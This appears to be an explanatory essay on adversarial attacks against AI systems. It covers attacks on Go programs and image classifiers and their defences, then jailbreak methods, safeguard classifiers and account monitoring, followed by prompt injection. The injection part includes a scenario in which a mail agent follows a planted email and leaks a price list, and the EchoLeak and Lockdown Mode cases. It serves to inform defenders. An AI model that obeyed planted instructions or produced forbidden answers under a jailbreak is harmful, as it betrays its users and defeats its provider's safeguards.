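The adversary itself lost to amateurs because it had only learned to exploit one weakness. A Go expert on the team learned the same weakness by studying the games, then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without help from a computer. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would practically never lose. The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs it had never played before.

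KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions that contained the trap. This is a mild form of adversarial training, in which developers add attacks to the training data so that the model learns to handle them. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo with this training, along with two other defences. In one, they alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. In the other, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different design of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design. They then trained new attackers against each:

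| Defended program | New attack | Positions explored per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack, which doesn't use a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New version of the ring trap | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained "atari" attack | 512 | 81% |
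| Vision transformer | Ring trap | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the new ring trap's win rate against the December 2023 version of KataGo fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo explored 65,536 positions. The "atari" attack won only 4% of games when KataGo explored 4,096 positions. But KataGo is already superhuman at about 64 positions per move, and the "atari" attacker took less than 5% as much computation to train as its opponent.

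Most of the successful attacks relied on some form of ring. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer noted that the "atari" attack and the attack on the vision transformer both still use one. A human player can learn to avoid all of these rings from a short explanation. The programs learned to avoid the rings they had trained against, but still lost to rings of a slightly different shape.

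Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a known attack took little computation. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. They think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually remove the weakness, if someone finds a way to produce it with less computation. The weakness may also arise because these programs learn mainly by playing against themselves. A program that never meets a different kind of opponent is unlikely to explore strange positions, and other training methods might do better. So the experiments don't prove that every highly capable system has such a weakness. They do show that a system can have one despite very high average skill, even in a game with fixed rules and a limited choice of moves.

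### Defences that failed and one that lasted

Many defences for image classifiers appeared to work when their inventors tested them but failed soon afterwards. Some tried to detect altered images, and Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten of these. Others made the gradient useless to an attacker, for example by adding a processing step through which it couldn't be calculated. The adversarial examples still exist under such a defence and are only harder to find by the usual method. Attackers can find them by replacing the added step with a smooth approximation. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a study that defeated 13 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed around a defence the attacker knows.

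Some newer defenses use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, to clean a suspicious image before a classifier sees it. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) note in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that adaptive attacks have broken these defenses too, partly because the defenses rely on randomness. An attacker can account for this randomness by averaging over many runs.

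Adversarial training has held up better than most defences. The developer looks for model settings θ that keep the loss low even after an attacker has done as much damage as the limit allows:

minimise over θ the sum of max L(x′, y), where each x′ lies within ε of a training image x

The training program attacks each image, often in about ten steps, and then adjusts the model to give the right answer anyway. An early version by Goodfellow and colleagues used the one-step attack and cut the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 90%, which fits the linear example, where random changes mostly cancel out.

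Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and data. A model's resistance to attacks on new images can start to fall during training even as its results on the training images keep improving. The most effective remedy so far has been to add synthetic images from a diffusion model. Huang and colleagues used up to 50 million of them for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images with only 50,000 real training examples. They also trained the classifier to match some of the diffusion model's internal representations, which further improved results on all three image sets they tried.

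### What robustness costs

Researchers compare defended models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs a standard combination of four attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 models on it with ordinary models that have no such defence. As of July 2026 the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024, so the best results there were about two years old:

| Image set | Largest change per pixel | Most robust model, normal images | Same model, under attack | Best ordinary model, normal images |
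|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the most robust model gets 6.4% of normal images wrong, about 13 times the 0.5% error rate of the best ordinary model. Some of this difference comes from the design of the models. When Bunzel compared robust ImageNet models with ordinary ones of the same design, the robust models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on normal images. An attacker who stays within the limit can still make the best robust ImageNet model wrong on 38% of images.

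This would probably not be worthwhile for the expense company. Its system would misread more genuine receipts every day to resist an attack that may never come, and many attacks would still succeed if they did come. The extra errors are easier to justify in a system that checks faces at a border.

The limit ε gives researchers a precise problem, but it is also somewhat artificial, because a real attacker can use any change that works. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether robust models see images more as people do. They generated 1,008 images, each designed to make two robust ImageNet models confidently disagree, and asked 60 people which of the two answers was right. On the images designed to make a given model disagree with another, that model matched people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time,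 no better than chance. The majority answer of the other participants predicted the same choices about 86% of the time.

These images were chosen to be difficult, so the models would do much better on ordinary photographs. Seventeen other robust models, not used to make the images, agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. But a model that resists small changes to familiar photographs can still have boundaries between categories that no person would draw.

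### Guarantees instead of tests

Passing a test shows only that a model withstood the attacks in the test. A certified defence proves that no change below a stated size can alter the answer. The proof is simple for the linear model in the earlier example. The sizes of its 1,000 weights add up to 100, so changes of less than 0.006 per feature can't bring its score of 0.6 down to zero. The earlier attack succeeded because it could change each feature by up to 0.01.

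This is much harder for neural networks. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares three approaches, including formal verification and randomised smoothing. Formal verification treats the network as a set of mathematical constraints and searches for a change to the input that would cause a wrong output. A complete search is NP-complete for common networks, so in practice it takes far too long for large ones. Randomised smoothing runs the model on many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote. A larger majority guarantees that the answer will withstand a larger change to the input, but every answer needs many runs and the guarantee holds only with high probability.

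The third approach limits how fast the model's scores can change. If the scores can never move more than K times as far as the input does, the model has a Lipschitz constant of at most K. With distance measured in a straight line, no change can alter the answer if it is smaller than

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · K)

If K is 1 and the two highest scores are 3.0 and 1.6, the safe distance is about 0.99. The calculation needs only one run of the model. Multiplying the limits of the layers gives an upper limit for the whole network, but in an ordinary network the product is usually so large that the guarantee is almost useless. Developers therefore build each layer with a limit of 1 and train the model to leave wide gaps between its scores.

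Certified models used to be small. *LipNeXt* (2026) scaled them up to billions of weights and got better results than earlier certified models on nearly every measure. At first, making the model larger raised its accuracy on normal images but lowered the share it could certify. Its developers used synthetic images to address this problem. An earlier model with 136 million weights classified 71.6% of normal CIFAR-10 images correctly and could guarantee a correct answer for 49.0% of the images against changes of up to 108/255 in straight-line distance.

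That 49% covers much smaller attacks than the 75.3% at the top of RobustBench. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a straight-line distance of about 443/255, roughly four times the distance covered by the 49%. Huang and colleagues note that certified models often do worse than adversarially trained ones against actual attacks, or take much longer to answer. A certificate also guarantees only that the answer is stable, not that the model read the receipt correctly.

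### Attacks outside the laboratory

Documented attacks by offenders are much cruder than those in research. ID.me, a face recognition service that several US states used to check benefit claimants, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020. According to Vassilev and colleagues, people wore masks or showed the camera deepfakes (AI-generated likenesses) or pictures of somebody else. Federal prosecutors later said that a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Many of these attempts resemble ordinary forgery more than they resemble changing the pixels of a genuine image.

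The clearest evidence about adversarial examples in everyday crime comes from a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Researchers looked at 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, covered or blurred parts of the images, and none seemed to have used a gradient. But the sample left out any page that fooled the detector completely, since the detector would not have marked it as uncertain. More sophisticated attacks could be missing for the same reason.

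Researchers have also defeated commercial malware detectors, including one made by Cylance, but only as demonstrations. Criminals have little reason to calculate adversarial changes while cropping a logo still works. At the expense company, too, forging a receipt is easier than calculating which pixels to change. Comparing the amount on each receipt with the card payment would catch an €18 meal claimed as €78 whichever method was used, though it would not make the model more robust.

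## Jailbreaking a model into doing what its developer forbids

A jailbreak gets around a model's training to refuse certain requests, like the one that makes the expense assistant describe a family dinner as a client meeting. Jailbreaks are easier to reuse than most altered images because the same wording often works for many requests and a person can read it and see roughly why it works.

### How developers train refusal

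A language model gets most of its abilities by learning to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. The developer later uses safety training to make it refuse harmful requests. People or other AI models compare possible answers to such requests, and training makes the preferred answers, often refusals, more likely.

A model refuses when a refusal is the most likely continuation of the text it has received, so a user can make another continuation more likely by changing that text.

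*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why jailbreaks work, one of which is a conflict between objectives. Training rewards a model for following instructions and continuing text plausibly as well as for refusing harmful requests, and a jailbreak can set these goals against each other. In one experiment, the researchers told GPT-4 to begin its answer with an enthusiastic agreement. The instruction looks harmless, so the model followed it, and a refusal then became unlikely because people rarely agree warmly and then decline in the next sentence. When the researchers replaced the agreement with a neutral greeting, the harmful answers stopped. They also got harmful answers by banning the words used in refusals. When they reversed those rules, GPT-4 gave no harmful answers.

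They called the other cause mismatched generalisation. A model learns language from a much wider range of text than its safety training covers. For instance, it may have learned a simple code from web pages, while nearly all its examples of refusal were in plain language. Such a model can read and answer a harmful request in code, but it has never learned to refuse one.

Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two of the best models of early 2023. They used 32 harmful requests based on the developers' own safety tests and another 317 that neither model would answer when asked directly. Attacks based on the two ideas got an on-topic answer to all 32 and to more than 96% of all the requests.

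Later researchers have mostly adopted this explanation, but it isn't settled. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a prominent hypothesis and says that the specific reasons for failure are poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested mismatched generalisation by combining techniques that a model resists individually, and reports supporting results. But a combination might also succeed because each technique makes refusal a little less likely, so this evidence doesn't separate the two causes very well.

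Wei and colleagues also argued that making models larger would not solve the problem and might make it worse, because a more capable model understands more kinds of disguised requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Davies reported that capability explains less than 10% of the variation in how well models resist jailbreaks. That agrees with the claim that size alone doesn't help, but gives little sign that larger models are more vulnerable.

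Since 2023, many models have begun to reason at length before they answer. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, because the model has more opportunity to detect a suspicious framing and a monitor has more text to inspect.

### Families of method

Jailbreaks are less varied than they appear in the research literature. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, extracted 2,521 distinct attacks on language models from 932 papers and classified 1,350 of them as jailbreaks. One method appeared under 29 names, and only about a fifth of newly reported attacks added anything to the classification.

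Many jailbreaks give the model a false context. The user invents a story in which a character gives the forbidden answer, or claims to be a researcher with permission to ask. The employee might tell the assistant that the finance director has already approved the dinner. Such claims exploit the conflict between objectives, because the model usually has no way to check them but would be useless to honest users if it never relied on what they said.

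Other methods disguise the wording of the request. Users encode it, translate it, replace sensitive terms with innocent ones, or split it into pieces for the model to reassemble. These methods rely mainly on gaps in safety training.

A user can spread a forbidden request over a conversation in which each message looks harmless and goes slightly further than the one before. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) argues that this works because the model's training to follow instructions carries over from turn to turn, while safety training at the time contained few long conversations.

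Attackers can also automate the search for jailbreaks. A program writes many versions of a request, sends them to the model, keeps those that came closest to working and varies them again. Often another language model writes the versions. Attackers who have a model's weights can use its gradient to find text that works, as in attacks on image classifiers, and then try that text on models whose weights they don't have. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Each universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests.

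Published success rates for these methods are hard to compare. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, ran 20 attacks and nine defences on 11 models and found that the ranking of attack types could reverse when they left out a single method. The measured rate also changed with the information they gave the program that judged the answers. Some models had low rates because they couldn't carry out the disguised request, not because they were safer. For example, a model that can't read a code is immune to requests written in it, but a later version that can read the code may comply.

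### Adding layers around the model

Providers that run models on their own servers can supplement refusal training with safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that block forbidden requests or answers. They can also monitor accounts for repeated jailbreak attempts and close the offending accounts. An attacker then has to find wording that gets past both the model's refusal training and the classifier, before repeated attempts get the account closed.

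The benefit of layering defenses depends on whether the layers fail in different ways. If refusal training and a classifier each miss one attack in ten, and their failures are unrelated, only one attack in a hundred will get past both. But a disguise that works on one language model may well work on another, in which case the second layer adds much less.

Anthropic has published the most detailed studies of safeguard classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow, such as explaining school chemistry, and what to block, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. They had a model without safety training write sample requests and answers for each category. They expanded this set by translating and rephrasing the samples and adding known jailbreaks, then trained one classifier to check requests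 and another to check answers. The answer classifier updates its score at every token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

The researchers invited 405 people to break an early version and offered rewards of up to $15,000. Participants had to find a single method that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, with a low estimate of just over 3,000. None of their reports answered all ten questions in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One appeared to do so only because a software error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier triggered.

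This early version refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained a less strict version, which they tested automatically, whereas the thousands of hours of human attacks had been on the early version. With the new classifiers, the model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, up from 14% without classifiers. They raised refusals in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

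*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how people later got past this design. Some attackers scattered a request through a long piece of computer code, so that each fragment looked harmless to the request classifier. Others had the model answer in metaphors or replacement names, so that the answer looked harmless without the question. Anthropic responded with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer together with the question. Because this takes more compute, the researchers put a classifier that needs less in front of it to select the exchanges it should check.

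In the latest version, a linear probe makes that first decision. A probe multiplies numbers from inside the running model by learned weights and adds them up, like the linear classifier in the pixel example. The model has already calculated these numbers, so the probe costs almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on a model with 27 billion weights, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion. When the probe's score is high enough, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a larger classifier also reads the exchange and the system combines the two:

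final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and the classifier make less similar mistakes than two separate classifiers do, which is probably why combining them works well.

In the results below, a serious flaw is an attack that answered more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Attack attempts | Serious flaws found | Real traffic refused |
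|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage system with probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

If the older classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, a system at 3.5% of their cost would add less than 1%. With a refusal rate of 0.05%, the system would stop one request in 2,000.

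The evidence for greater security is weaker. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the newest system and found no method that got it to answer all eight questions, but they also made the fewest attempts. They found one flaw in 198,000 attempts. At the flaw rate of the two-stage system without the probe, they would have expected fewer than two, so this result is little evidence that the newest system is more secure. Experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

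These classifiers also cover only weapons. If an employee asked for a false account of a dinner, the only safeguard would be the model's training to refuse.

### Why closing accounts helps

A jailbreak that rarely works can still be dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

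1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each jailbreak attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the provider closes the account after five attempts, the chance falls to 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The difference is entirely due to monitoring, because the model is equally easy to jailbreak in both cases.

An attacker with 200 accounts can again make a thousand attempts, which is one reason stolen keys are useful to jailbreakers. Real attempts also aren't independent. An attacker will do better than the formula predicts by learning from each refusal, and worse by repeating a method that the classifier reliably recognises. Monitoring also does little against someone who copies a universal jailbreak, because they may need only one attempt.

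Providers can't automatically close every account that sets off five alarms, because a company that sends 10,000 harmless requests a month would set off about five at a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. A chemistry laboratory would probably set off more. Someone has to review what the account was doing, or the provider has to allow more jailbreak attempts before acting.

An attacker can also take a refused request to a different provider. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, describes the result as a race in which attackers will probably try other models until they give up, draw enough attention to get caught, or find one that complies.

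### The cost of breaking four leading models

In July 2026 FAR.AI published a comparison of how much those models differ. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak components, mostly from papers, code collections and online forums. Some components contain the harmful request, while others add a persona, disguise the text or follow up on the first answer. They adapted the components instead of copying them because providers quickly block the exact wording of well-known jailbreaks. The components can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500.

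The test requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats, with 72 requests in each of these five domains. Half were technical questions whose answers would have little legitimate use, and half stated a harmful aim openly. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. Those that worked on at least half moved on to 24 new requests, and those that also passed that round moved on to all 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one domain.

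Another AI model graded the answers. The researchers checked 600 of its grades by hand and found that it had wrongly reported a jailbreak in 2.3% of the failed attempts but missed 23.6% of the real ones. The true numbers are therefore probably somewhat higher than these:

| Model (developer) | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
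|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

About one in 16 random combinations worked on Grok 4.5, as did more than three in four of the expert's. In the cyber domain alone, the estimated cost for Grok fell to $24. The technical report supports a narrower claim than FAR.AI's announcement, which says the $58 attack drew harmful information from every domain. In the report, success in one domain was enough to count, and the expert's combinations included no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, though they had included ten for its predecessor, Grok 4.3. SpaceXAI evidently fixed the weakness in biology but left the other four domains about as vulnerable as before, or more so.

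The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound, because the researchers found no combination that worked. If one in 1,000 random combinations worked on Claude Fable 5, a test of 1,000 would still find none of them about 37% of the time. The dollar figures are also for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. FAR.AI had attacked versions of Anthropic's classifiers before, and Anthropic may already have fixed some of the weaknesses that FAR.AI's testers know best.

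Timm and colleagues also proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks reliably produces usable help with these weapons or with cyberattacks. Every defence the standard requires is public and already used by more than one leading developer, so a developer whose model fails has left out available protection. Passing shows only that the model resists common attacks. The researchers recommend meeting the standard with several layers of defence, including monitors that read a model's reasoning and filters that can decode disguised text.

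The standard leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which take more resources but work better against strong defences. This omission probably explains why other testers have had more success. A skilled team that studies one model for a day poses a different threat from a program that tries a fixed list of attacks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times story from May, reports that the AI Security Institute's team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in either of the OpenAI models it tested a month or two later.

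By December 2025, the AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. But according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, one model took 40 times as much expert effort to break as another released six months earlier, for certain kinds of malicious request. Davies describes a similar increase, from 10 minutes to seven hours, and attributes such gains to investment in engineering rather than to more intelligent models.

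A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break won't stop a government or a well-funded gang. It may stop someone with little skill who is acting alone, as long as nobody publishes the jailbreak and no model that is easier to jailbreak can do the same job.

### How much harm a jailbreak adds

How much a successful jailbreak matters depends on the answer it produces. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* defines uplift as how far a response moves someone towards an outcome they couldn't otherwise have reached, or couldn't have reached as quickly or reliably. By this definition, a confident but wrong answer about a weapon gives no uplift, and the expense assistant gives little to an employee who could have made up a client meeting without it.

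Sharma and colleagues argue that a model can seriously help a non-expert only if its answers are reliably accurate, detailed and available for nearly every step of a long process. A beginner can't tell which instruction is wrong, and one error may ruin the attempt. Researchers who study weapons therefore concentrate on universal jailbreaks. One answer is enough for other harms, such as a threatening message or a fake sexual image.

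Some jailbreaks also make the model less competent, which researchers call the jailbreak tax. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect by giving Claude Opus 4 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model normally got 74.2% right, but it got 32.3% and 49% under two jailbreaks that broke up the request and disguised the answer. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the first jailbreak left very little expertise to exploit.

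This supports the critics who say that jailbroken chatbots give poor advice, but that advice may soon improve. Timm and colleagues cite 2026 research in which the jailbreak tax disappears as models become more capable. The large gap between the two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 also suggests that attackers can look for methods that impair the model's performance less. For instance, a false story in plain language doesn't require the model to decode anything.

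FAR.AI's comparison doesn't show how dangerous the successful jailbreaks were, because its graders checked whether answers were specific and relevant but left accuracy for future versions. Timm and colleagues point to terrorists, lone attackers and state hackers who have used AI models, but those cases alone don't show how much the models helped.

### Models that anyone can download

Most of these defences depend on the provider running the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run these open-weight models without the developer's classifiers or monitoring, and try any number of jailbreaks unnoticed.

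The user can also remove the refusals altogether. Safety training works by adjusting the model's weights, so further training can undo it. Hong and colleagues describe attacks that overwrite a model's refusals by training it on other examples, and attacks that edit selected weights directly. A user can even write the opening words of the model's answer, which removes the need for a prompt that gets it to comply.

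Jailbreaking has become so ordinary that FAR.AI's researchers used a jailbroken version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, to write many of their harmful test requests. They had other open-weight models rate the technical requests because closed models frequently refused to. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro's built-in safeguards and found them brittle in several high-risk areas.

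A more lasting approach is to filter dangerous knowledge out of the data from which the model learns. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that such filtering works well for open-weight protein models and does little damage to their other abilities. But a user who has the missing data may be able to undo the filtering by training the model on it.

Open-weight models therefore limit what safeguards on closed models can achieve. The institute found that recent open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. For abilities that open-weight models will soon match, even a perfect safeguard on a closed model mainly delays access, which gives software makers time to fix flaws before everyone has the means to find them.

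## Prompt injection through the content a model reads

A prompt injection misleads a model through text in an email, web page or shared file that the model reads for its user. Unlike a jailbreak, which the user types, the text comes from someone else, who doesn't need an account with the AI provider.

### Why a model can't reliably tell content from commands

A model receives instructions and outside content in a single stream of text and processes both with the same calculations. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* explains that software labels each piece with a short marker in front of it, and that only these markers distinguish a user's instruction from a sentence in a stranger's email.

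Developers train models to give the provider's and the user's words more weight than text returned by a tool. This tendency is learned, like refusal, and can fail on wording that the training didn't cover. Protection against SQL injection is more reliable, because a programmer can send a database the command and the visitor's data separately, and the database never runs the data as a command.

It would be hard to build the same protection into a language model, since people often want a model to act on what it reads. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document with an instruction to send the completed report to a certain address. A user who asks for a summary wants the agent to report that instruction, while a user who asks the agent to do what the document says wants it to follow the instruction. A filter that checks only the document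 can't distinguish these two cases.

### From a planted paragraph to a leak

Suppose the expense company also gives its staff a mail agent that can search a mailbox, open attachments and send messages. A fraudster who wants next year's price list sends a sales manager what looks like a routine notice about a trade fair, which the manager never opens. Near the end of the notice, the fraudster asks whoever is handling the message to find the latest price list and send it to an address that resembles the organiser's.

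On Monday the manager asks the agent to summarise the weekend's mail. The software fetches 40 messages and adds them to the text stream after the request. When the model reaches the fraudster's paragraph, it may treat it as another instruction, because its training rewarded it for following instructions. It requests a search for the price list, and the software runs the search with the manager's permissions and adds the list to the same text stream. The model then requests an email to the fraudster's address with the list attached, and the software sends it. Finally, the agent writes an accurate summary of all 40 messages, including one line about the trade fair.

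The manager has no reason to suspect anything, because the company's logs show an employee's account sending a document to what looks like a business contact.

Taking away the agent's ability to send mail might not prevent the leak. Loading a web page or picture sends its address to an outside server, and that address can contain stolen text. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and some way to send data out. The mail agent has all three, and removing any one would have kept the price list inside the company, though a planted paragraph could still have spoiled the summary.

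### How the remedy differs from that for jailbreaks

In a prompt injection the user is the victim, and the act the attacker wants may be harmless in itself. The manager might well ask the agent to send a price list to a trade fair on another day. Refusal training teaches a model to recognise forbidden requests, which this isn't, and safeguard classifiers trained to spot questions about weapons wouldn't flag it either.

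Closing accounts works fairly well against people who try one jailbreak after another, but it does little here. Any alarm would come from the manager's account, and the fraudster has no account to close. The fraudster isn't told how the agent responded to the email, but anyone who can buy the same product can practise on their own mailbox first.

### What the term covers

Researchers disagree on whether a jailbreak is a kind of prompt injection. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, count it as one. Their examples include "DAN", an early jailbreak in which users got past ChatGPT's content filters through role-play. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) defines prompt injection as an attack by a third party, which excludes DAN. Other researchers call it "direct" injection when a user's own message overrides the provider's instructions and "indirect"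 injection when the overriding text arrives in outside content. They treat jailbreaking as separate because its aim is forbidden content. The broad sense of prompt injection has also appeared in trade-secret suits, where the person accused of it was the user.

The broad sense suits people who study how models fail, because the same techniques often work in both settings. In August 2026 the security company Adversa AI described using one technique in both. A page containing the attack made xAI's Grok give away a user's data, and typing the attack into Google's Gemini made it write content it normally refuses to write.

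The narrow sense of "prompt injection", which excludes jailbreaks, is more useful to someone who has to protect a mailbox. A vendor that counts jailbreaks as injections can report a low success rate for "prompt injection" after testing mostly forbidden questions, and a customer couldn't tell from that figure whether a planted email would work. The two attacks also need different defenses. A company can forbid its agent to send anything because of what a stranger's email says, but that rule doesn't stop a jailbreak, because the instructions come from the person the agent is supposed to obey.

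Knowing who wrote an instruction isn't always enough to classify a case. A job applicant who hides a line of praise in a CV for an AI screener to read is a third party giving a model instructions, but the applicant's purpose is closer to gaming a test than to stealing data.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by looking things up in their mail, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw they called EchoLeak, which let a single email from outside a company make Copilot leak what it had looked up. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) reports that an attacker could obtain anything in the text Copilot was working from, including the chat history and any documents or messages it had fetched to answer a question.

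The employee only had to ask Copilot an ordinary work question that led it to retrieve the attacker's email along with other material. Security researchers call this a zero-click flaw because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

Microsoft had three safeguards against the attack: a classifier that looked for planted instructions, a filter that removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, and a list of approved sites from which the page could load pictures. The researchers found a way around each. The classifier missed the email because the email was worded as a request to its human recipient and never mentioned AI. Ravia concedes that such an email is inherently hard to detect, since office workers often get messages asking them to find and send things.

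Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. It found no sign that anyone had used the flaw against customers. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips certain links and embedded images from external email. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using external email in some contexts, though Copilot may then miss information the employee wanted.

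Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. According to both records, an attacker needed no privileges and no action from the user.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production AI system. That description is generous, since the flaw has no known victims. The basic pattern was also older, and Willison had already seen it in a dozen products. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw from February 2024 in which a phishing email made the assistant gather sensitive information from the inbox and put it in a link. The victim still had to click the link, which EchoLeak did not require.

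A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when users connected it to Gmail. The stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored its own computers and network might not have noticed the theft. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

### The 2026 flaws in Grok and ChatGPT

Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) reports that an attacker could steal chat data from a user who asked Grok to summarise a web page the attacker had prepared, without the user clicking on anything or seeing a warning. *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (Arntz, 2026) reports that the attack also exposed the user's location. Adversa AI told xAI about the problem in June and could still reproduce the attack on 19 August. It published its findings so that others could build protections, but withheld the working attack. Google did better with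 the related weakness in Gemini, where Adversa AI's success rate fell sharply over the summer but did not reach zero.

The ChatGPT case involved Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that OpenAI had built to stop such leaks. OpenAI offered it to organisations in February 2026 and to personal accounts in June. The setting removes ways for data to get out without changing the model. When it is on, ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages instead of live ones, can't download files, and may not show pictures in its ordinary answers. Deep Research and Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on its own, are unavailable.

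Researchers at the security company Check Point found a way around ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), the flaw was in a feature that previews web pages inside a chat. An attacker could use it to take chat data while Lockdown Mode was on, and in the desktop application this could happen without a click. The attacker could also show a fake ChatGPT update window to trick the user into installing malicious software. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September, and Check Point's findings came out in early November.

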